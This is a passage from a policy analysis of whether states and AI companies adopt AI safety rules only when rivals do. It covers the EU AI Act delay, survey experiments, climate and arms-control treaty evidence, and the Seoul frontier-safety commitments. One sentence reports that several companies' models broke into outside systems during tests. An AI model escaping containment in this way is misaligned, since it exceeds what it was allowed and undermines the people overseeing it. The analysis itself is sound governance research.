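The EU has since delayed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date for most of these systems, including hiring and credit tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

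When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave practical reasons. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would show companies how to meet the duties, and many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce them. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or on the later dates if they still weren't, but legislators settled on fixed dates.

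In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused that week but proposed a delay four months later. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

The details of the postponement offer less evidence that the EU feared acting alone. The new timetable doesn't depend on the United States or China, so the postponed duties will start in December 2027 even if neither country has adopted anything similar. A government that feared restraining itself while its rivals raced would probably have relaxed the duties on frontier models first. The EU left those in place and postponed duties on European banks, manufacturers and employers. Missing standards and industry pressure explain that choice better.

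But these explanations overlap. The companies that wanted a pause argued that the Act hurt Europe in global competition, which is an objection to Europe regulating alone. Foreign competition probably strengthened the case for a delay, and the missing standards made the delay easy to defend.

### A company that stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a written example of conditional adoption. From 2023 it committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

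Anthropic's main reason for not committing to pause alone was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to commit alone while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that would stop a determined state from stealing a model. It still said it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This position is close to the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which pausing alone is viable only for the leader.

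OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's stated reasons do not prove its motives, because a company that simply wanted to drop a burdensome promise would have given much the same ones. The pledge also constrained Anthropic little while dangerous capabilities seemed remote, and the company gave it up as they came closer. A government is also in a somewhat different position, because it can bind every developer on its territory and has only foreign ones to worry about, while Anthropic cannot stop any of its rivals.

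### What seven publics want from AI rules

Governments also have to consider what their citizens will accept. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. They set quotas for age, gender and education to make each sample resemble the national population.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals on AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

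Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points. That figure includes the roughly 43 per cent of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, the numbers imply that people picked the safety proposal about three times in five. Respondents also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large. The results by country were less uniform:

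| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
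| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so international rules had the least support in the two countries that matter most to an agreement on frontier AI. Perhaps people in a leading country think their country has more to lose from a common rule. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that attitudes to trade and the environment also tend to reflect a country's competitive position.

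The experiment did not vary which other countries would take part or whether they would comply, so it cannot show whether people's support for international rules depends on what other countries do. Someone in Shanghai who chose national rules may have doubted that Americans would follow international ones, or may simply have trusted Beijing more. Someone in Munich who chose international rules may have assumed that everyone would follow them.

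Respondents preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing, which would make sense if people care more about common rules where foreign conduct can hurt them. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned further towards safety, while left-right ideology made no difference to any of the preferences. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs leaned less strongly towards safety, which may matter because most senior officials come from that group.

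Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, does not match what Americans want. They may be right, but none of the proposals mentioned any trade-offs. People might choose differently if safety meant more expensive services or a weaker economy.

### How people react to other countries' climate policies

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) tests how support for a climate agreement changes with its cost and the number of countries taking part. In the summer of 2012, Bechtel and Scheve showed pairs of invented agreements to 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The agreements differed in their cost to households, how countries would share that cost, how many countries took part, their share of world emissions, who monitored the countries, and what penalties they faced.

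In the researchers' draft, raising the number of members from 20 to 80 made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement, and raising it to 160 made them 15 points more likely. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013), a Stanford University summary of the published study, gives about 15 points for 80 countries. Cost mattered most. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 per cent of GDP reduced support by 10 points, so by the draft's figures 60 extra members roughly offset the doubling. According to Jordan, good design could also raise support for an agreement from 29 to 47 per cent in the United States and turn a minority into a majority in the other three countries.

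People may care how many countries join an agreement because they think it fair that others contribute, or because they think a larger agreement will work better. Bechtel and Scheve found signs of both. They asked respondents how much of a gift card they would share with another winner, depending on how much that winner had given them. Those whose generosity depended most on the other person's were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement. Having 160 members instead of 20 also raised support by 20 points among people who strongly supported climate cooperation, but by only 9 among the rest, which suggests that effectiveness mattered too.

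Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that 79 per cent of people in a 2009 poll of the United States and twelve European countries wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 per cent wanted their country to act whether or not the other countries at the Copenhagen climate talks reached an agreement. Just 8 per cent wanted it to act only if the others did.

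People may give high-minded answers to questions like these. Tingley and Tomz found no sign that respondents assumed action would be free, since those who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act alone as other respondents. They also gave 708 American adults five scenarios, ranging from a large increase in other countries' fossil fuel use to a large cut, and asked what the United States should do in each. They scored the answers from −100 (use much more fossil fuel) to 100 (use much less).

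The average score was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when they burned more fuel. After a small increase abroad, 7 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to do less and 9 per cent wanted it to do more to make up for the damage. The sample came from an online marketplace for odd jobs and had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, though Republicans reacted in much the same way.

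This asymmetry largely reconciles the two studies. Most people are willing for their country to act alone, but some will go further if other countries act too. Other countries' conduct therefore seems to affect how strict a rule people will accept more than whether they will accept one at all.

In a repeated game, countries can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if others do not cooperate. A democratic government cannot easily make that threat if its voters do not want to retaliate by polluting more. Tingley and Tomz found much more support for economic sanctions and public criticism than for this kind of retaliation, especially when the other country was violating a treaty.

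Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, ran a simpler test on 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain. One group read that their own country had decided to introduce a carbon tax, and a second read that other major economies had decided to do the same. Support was 53 per cent in the first group and 59 per cent in the second. The difference is modest, but only the second figure is a clear majority, as the first is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

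The researchers also told some respondents how well experts expected the tax to work. When experts expected it to prevent most of the damage from climate change, other countries' participation raised support from 57 to 62 per cent. When they expected it to prevent only a little, participation made almost no difference. A government that cites Chinese participation to win support for an AI agreement might also have to persuade voters that the agreement would work.

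In a second experiment that included Americans, Bechtel and colleagues varied what climate policy would cost at home and abroad. Respondents disliked higher costs abroad about a third as much as higher costs at home, whereas pure free-riders would want foreigners to pay as much as possible. The respondents may have expected pressure to match the higher foreign costs or felt sorry for the people paying them.

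Voters who would punish a country for violating a treaty might still want their own country to stay in it. In experiments in China and the United States, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that broken promises are unlikely to reduce public support for the Paris agreement itself (*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, 2019). The finding is especially relevant to AI because these two countries would have to trust each other most.

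Conditional promises may not help to persuade other countries' citizens. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy only if the pledge was unconditional. An offer to limit AI if another country does the same could still persuade that country's government, which can bargain over the condition, but it is less likely to persuade the public there.

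### American polls on the race with China

Researchers could directly test whether citizens wait for others on AI by telling some people that China had accepted a rule, telling others that it had refused, and comparing the two groups' support for the rule. An early survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* named China, but it asked some Americans to rate their own country's AI research and others to rate China's. More recent polls mostly ask people to choose between caution and competition. These questions present China as a rival that will not slow down, so they come close to measuring support for acting alone.

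Polls show high support for putting caution on AI ahead of international competition. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, a majority of whom wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a poll that the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned as part of its campaign for AI rules.

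But Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In the same March 2025 poll, Change Research found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports "a resounding yes" when researchers asked 2,000 Americans whether leadership in AI mattered. Gallup likewise found that people favoured both American progress in AI and rules for safety, and that most supported cooperation with other countries. Politicians could therefore cite a poll in support of almost any policy in this area. People can support both American leadership and safety rules without contradiction until a rule forces them to choose, and few have experienced the results of such a choice.

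Many Americans don't think their country is ahead in AI. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 31 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women thought China was more advanced, while 18 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women thought the United States was. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind needs a much stronger fear of catastrophe before it will pause alone. Separate polls cannot show whether the people who think China is ahead are also among those who want caution, but if they are, they are not reasoning like the states in that model.

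### Winners and losers at home

Citizens may be willing to go first while their governments are not. One explanation is that the main obstacle is domestic politics. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argues this about climate policy. A carbon tax hurts coal companies, heavy industry and their workers, and helps solar manufacturers and people exposed to floods or drought. On this view, a country's policy depends mainly on which side has more political power, so it should change when a new coalition takes office, even if nothing has changed abroad.

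Aklin and Mildenberger argued that if free riding were the main problem, governments would match each other's policies and do little without an agreement to limit free riding. They reviewed the history of climate policy and found support for neither prediction.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that neither prediction follows from standard models of collective action, so the tests could not show whether free riding matters. An example supports their argument. Suppose each tonne of carbon a country cuts prevents 10 dollars of climate damage at home and 90 dollars elsewhere. A selfish government will make every cut that costs less than 10 dollars a tonne, even without a treaty and whatever other countries do. But it will refuse every cut that costs between 10 and 100 dollars a tonne, although the world would gain from them.

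A better test is whether countries with more people set higher carbon prices. A country with a larger share of the world's population suffers more of the damage from its own emissions, so a self-interested government there should set a higher price. Carbon prices in 2020 did not show that pattern after adjustment for other influences. This supports the domestic explanation, although other factors could be hiding the effect of size. Aklin and Mildenberger also maintained their position in a 2023 reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

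Evidence that countries respond to one another is hard to interpret too. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that other countries have pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much in emission cuts as the United States, and suggests that American policy can help bring about those cuts. But a ratio of pledges cannot show that one country's pledge caused another's, and the ratio is highest around the middle of the century partly because America's share of world emissions will have shrunk. The carbon tax experiment is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to hear about other countries. It found an effect of six points, which suggests that foreign conduct matters but that domestic politics could still matter a great deal.

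The two explanations can work together, because those who would lose from a rule can argue that it would help foreign rivals. American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol made this argument in the Senate, and it is common in debates about AI. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that surveys voters, sums up the case made by opponents of AI regulation as a warning that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China". A lobbyist may use the argument cynically, but it works only if some legislators believe it.

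AI differs from climate change in ways that make waiting for others more reasonable. When Germany cuts its carbon emissions, China's do not usually rise by the same amount. But a dangerous model that an American company decides not to build could be built in Beijing about six months later, if Scher and colleagues are right about the gap. Many officials also believe that leading in AI could bring military power, which emitting more carbon does not. The willingness to act alone on climate that Tingley and Tomz found may therefore not extend to pausing frontier AI development. It is more likely to extend to testing and containment, which reduce a developer's own accidents whatever its rivals do.

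Domestic politics also differs, because it is less settled who would win and lose from AI rules than it is for coal and solar power under climate policy. The direct costs of a rule on frontier AI would fall on a few rich companies, which can organise more easily than the millions of people the rule would make slightly safer. But the heads of some of those companies have asked for common standards, which could favour them over smaller competitors.

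The United States signed the Seoul Declaration but refused to sign the Paris statement nine months later, which offers a rough test of the domestic explanation for AI. China had not loosened its AI rules in the meantime, and it signed the Paris statement. The United States had a new president. However, American officials also had a new reason to fear falling behind, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the American frontier in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit.

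## Compliance and effect in earlier agreements

A government that waits for others to comply with a rule also needs to know what their compliance would achieve. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

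Suppose 100 AI developers run 1,000 dangerous experiments a year. Ninety-five of them run 8 each, and five large ones run 48 each. A loose rule would allow each developer 10 experiments a year, and a strict rule would allow 2.

| | No rule | Loose rule (limit of 10) | Strict rule (limit of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 small developers | 8 each | 8 each | 2 each |
| 35 small developers | 8 each | 8 each | 4 each |
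| 5 large developers | 48 each | 48 each | 48 each |
| Total experiments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Compliance | – | 95% | 60% |

The loose rule has 95 per cent compliance but prevents no experiments. The strict rule halves the number of experiments even though forty developers break it, partly because 35 of those forty cut back, but not by enough to meet the limit.

Who complies also matters. Suppose the five large developers obeyed the strict rule, while five more of the small ones only cut back to 4. Compliance would still be 60 per cent, but the total would fall to 280. Frontier AI resembles this example in that a few developers account for most of the development.

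Low compliance can also weaken a rule over time, which the table doesn't show. If the 60 developers who obey the strict rule do so only because they expect others to, they may stop when they notice that 40 don't. A high compliance rate can therefore help a rule last, even though it is a poor measure of what the rule achieves.

### Chayes and Chayes against Downs, Rocke and Barsoom

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could prove this. They ask, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think it sensible to assume that states tend to comply, because following a rule saves officials from weighing the pros and cons every time, governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests,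 and most governments accept that the law binds them.

On this view, few violations are deliberate. Often the treaty is unclear, the state lacks the money or expertise to carry it out, or the required changes take time. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to regulate power stations and drivers, and may fail despite trying. Most AI rules would also require states to regulate companies and individuals.

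The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how an unclear rule can lead to a breach. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that this radar broke the treaty and agreed to remove it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute because the violation did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a large missile defence.

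Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs acceptable rather than perfect compliance, much as police tolerate drivers who go a little over the speed limit. The acceptable level should be higher where states rely heavily on each other's conduct, as they would under a limit on frontier AI.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply, but argue that they may do so without much enforcement because they choose treaties that are easy to keep. They illustrate this with a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

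Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper rules need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each can gain by cheating, and the other can respond by suspending the agreement. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and even a threat to abandon the agreement for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much countries value future gains.

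The history of arms control offers some support. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers and bombers but would still have allowed the two superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade rules and their enforcement, by contrast, became stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT system in 1995, was designed to authorise retaliation automatically unless every member objected. That system has weakened because the organisation's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019.

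Some violations also look deliberate. Under the naval arms treaty the great powers signed in Washington in 1922, Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent larger than announced. Unclear wording or a lack of expertise are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The case of oil tankers supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Negotiators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and owners complied almost perfectly despite the cost. Inspectors could check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports those who emphasise transparency. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and this penalty is probably why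 inspection worked so well.

Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what a high compliance rate can prove, but they do not show that every deep agreement needs penalties. They say that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They also acknowledge that the arms agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement, though they attribute this partly to the collapse of the Soviet system.

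The two sides nearly agree on one point. Chayes and Chayes say that essential states may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and may settle for a looser agreement. Doubts about compliance can therefore reduce an agreement's depth without reducing the number of countries that sign it. Anyone who tests conditional adoption by counting signatures would miss this effect.

### Who signs

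Comparing countries that signed a treaty with those that didn't is a poor way to measure its effect, because countries that already behave well may be more likely to sign. Suppose that 50 cautious countries each test 80 per cent of their new AI models and 50 careless ones each test 20 per cent. Then 45 of the cautious countries and 5 of the careless ones sign a treaty on testing. Even if the treaty changes nothing, its members test 74 per cent of their models on average and the other countries 26 per cent, a gap of 48 points that an observer could mistake for the treaty's effect.

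Political scientists call this selection bias. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which members promise not to restrict certain international payments. The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier found that countries which accepted this obligation behaved better. After accounting for the conditions that led countries to accept it, Von Stein found that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain them.

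Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and also change what they do. In the example above, if the treaty made every member test 10 points more, the gap would grow to 58 points, 10 of them caused by the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's statistical method and still found an effect when they used a different one. The exchange leaves the size of the effect uncertain, even for a rule with decades of data.

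Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. A repressive government may sign a human rights treaty to win diplomatic favour, and its later abuses then count against the treaty. Researchers therefore need to know why states signed before they can tell whether a simple comparison overstates or understates the treaty's effect.

### A review of 224 studies

The broadest attempt to measure treaty effects is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 11 databases and found 24,096 records, of which 224 were quantitative studies of treaties' effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author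 Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The review covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it provides no direct evidence about a US–China agreement.

| Policy area | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | No significant intended effect |
| Human rights | No significant intended effect; some signs of harm |
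| Humanitarian | No significant intended effect |
| Maritime | No significant intended effect |
| Security | No significant intended effect |

The researchers compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without four features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. It meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better, especially in those with fewer than about five countries.

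The paper's title, which states that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", is stronger than the evidence allows. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, say that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. These are very different findings. The 53 treaties in the analysis are also not a random sample of the more than 250,000 that exist.

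Combining such varied treaties creates further problems. To compare child labour with trade flows, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate. Suppose one treaty cuts tariffs by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.2 points. Its z-statistic is 5, well above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Another treaty cuts serious accidents by 50 per cent, but accidents are rare and the standard error is 30 points, so its z-statistic is only about 1.7. The second treaty could matter much more and still appear ineffective by this measure.

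An average can also hide treaties that work. The World Bank describes the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty to protect the ozone layer, as widely regarded as a success. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included separate analyses by policy area, enforcement, number of countries and study design. These help, but a category like security can still include treaties as different as those on landmines and nuclear weapons.

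Most surprisingly, the review associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Almost every country has ratified the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with its members. Human rights monitors may also have become better at finding abuses over the same period. The result is a good reason to study the convention further, but it does not show that the convention made children worse off.

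The finding on enforcement also has more than one possible explanation. Penalties may make treaties work, or states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. It is similarly unclear why effects were largest when countries signed, smaller when they ratified, and absent when treaties came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations change what governments see as acceptable conduct. But governments may sign just after deciding to change for other reasons, in which case the treaty would not have caused the change.

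Trade treaties worked whether or not they contained enforcement provisions. This does not necessarily contradict Downs and colleagues, because a country can retaliate against a trading partner without permission from a treaty body. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, so there can be more enforcement than a treaty's text provides for. In AI, the closest equivalent would be a threat to withhold chips, models or access to a market.

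Despite its flaws, the review gives reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work just because countries signed it or had to publish reports. It offers moderate support for small groups of countries and for penalties. It does not show that a declaration without penalties is worthless, because it covered only treaties, and only a small share of them.

### The Seoul safety commitments

AI companies have already made promises that can be partly checked. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by leading developers. Sixteen companies agreed at first, and four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

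Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit that month. The framework had to:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds
- say what it would do if a model reached them

Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to assign responsibility and resources for this work, to tell the public how they were carrying it out, and to explain how outsiders such as governments and independent experts were involved.

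Each company sets its own thresholds for the promise not to develop a model, so it can keep the promise by setting a threshold that it doesn't expect to reach. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that formal regulation would eventually have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by an American research group that tests AI models, showed little further progress as of December 2025:

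| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, while Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese companies that signed were in the last group, as was Mistral. In November 2026, Mistral signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (the Paris Call). The Government of the Netherlands published the declaration, which lists the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork.

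By this count, 60 per cent of the companies complied with the promise to publish. The effect on publication was smaller than that, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The best evidence that the commitments had an effect is that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days or so of February 2025, just before the deadline. They might have published anyway, but the deadline probably made them do it sooner.

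Publication is weak evidence of a framework's quality, and METR states that it does not endorse the substance of the documents it lists. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or set out a systematic way to look for unknown risks. A company that combined the best practices from the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

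The criteria are demanding, and AI developers lack the decades of accident data that nuclear operators have. But neither fact excuses the lack of pause thresholds, which the companies promised at Seoul. The result also shows that many companies could improve just by copying their competitors.

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel was similarly harsh that month. It graded eight developers, including several that had not made the Seoul commitments, and gave none better than a D for their plans to prevent existential risks. Both reviews found that the companies have not explained how they would control much more powerful systems, though both were mostly assessments of what companies disclose.

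### From documents to conduct

Some evidence suggests that frameworks affect what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and safeguards against biological and chemical weapons misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI took similar precautions that July for its ChatGPT agent. These measures cost money and restricted some uses. But both companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the measures are better evidence for the effect of frameworks than for the effect of the Seoul commitments.

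Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish detailed safety information about it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The promise sets no deadline for publishing such information, so the dispute resembles those over unclear treaty wording that Chayes and Chayes describe.

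In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. This is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to develop a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Arguably, Anthropic remains free to revise its own thresholds and procedures, but if so, a company can release itself from the promise whenever it wants.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all published frameworks before their models broke into outside systems during tests. The break-ins show that a company can publish a framework and still fail at basic containment. They do not prove that the frameworks had no effect, since there might have been more accidents without them.

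Chayes and Chayes describe an earlier case in which the party bound by a rule also interpreted it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defences without breaking the ABM Treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against detailed internal rules, and Chayes and Chayes believe it did so conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. AI companies at least publish their frameworks, but outsiders rarely see enough of the tests to judge whether a company applied its rules correctly.

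### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has a broader reporting system but less demanding promises. The OECD opened the system in February 2025 and asks developers how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, handle incidents, label AI-generated content, organise their internal oversight and invest in safety research. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

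In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller organisations. Many participants described testing their systems for weaknesses and publishing documents about their models. Methods for labelling AI-generated content were generally at an early stage outside the largest technology companies.

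A common set of questions makes it easier to find out what companies say they do. But an answer such as "we test models before release" could describe a week of work by independent experts or an afternoon of automated tests. Companies that build frontier models also face different risks from those that only use them, so similar answers may mean different things.

The reports cannot show that the code changed anyone's conduct. Companies had often adopted the practices they described for other reasons, and the 20 organisations volunteered to report, so they may have been more careful than those that did not. A second report from the same company could reveal a change, but not whether the code caused it. To establish that, researchers would need evidence of what the company had planned to do before it joined, or a comparison with similar companies that did not report.

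Hoffman and colleagues found no link between transparency procedures and better results in the treaties they studied, which is discouraging for a system that consists almost entirely of such procedures. The reports could still be useful to somebody with power over the companies. For example, a government buying AI systems could require suppliers to report, check their answers and reject any that answered falsely. Under the code itself, a company that stops reporting loses little more than good publicity.

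## Agreement terms that make joining safer

A treaty can give governments more to lose by staying out or cheating than a voluntary code or summit declaration does. It can also make joining less risky by letting a state commit before it knows whether others will, paying members that would otherwise lose, and allowing a state to leave if its rivals cheat.

### Binding nobody until enough states have joined

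A government may fear that it will ratify a treaty while its main rivals stay out. Many treaties address this fear with an entry-into-force threshold, a minimum number or a list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

The two-state example shows why a ratification threshold helps. Each state gets 4 if both comply and 2 if both defect, and a state that complies alone gets 0. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if both ratify. If A ratifies and B refuses, the treaty binds neither, and A gets 2, the same as if it had refused. If B ratifies too, A can get 4. As long as A would be willing to keep the treaty, it loses nothing by ratifying first. But the threshold doesn't prevent cheating, so once the treaty is in force, A still has to worry about whether B will comply.

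The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a very demanding threshold. It bans all nuclear explosions and takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These were the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, 179 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 are missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports:

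- The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

The threshold made sense, because no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while another kept the option, but it gave each of the 44 states a veto. Even if each were 98 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 41 per cent (0.98⁴⁴). Naming a state can also harden its opposition. India objected to a clause that made its ratification a condition, and it blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Supporters had to take the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

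The treaty may still have done some good. Fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades, and India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the known tests since the treaty opened for signature. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) says that every signatory complies, though Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Some of this restraint came before the treaty, since the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing by 1992. It also may not last, because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

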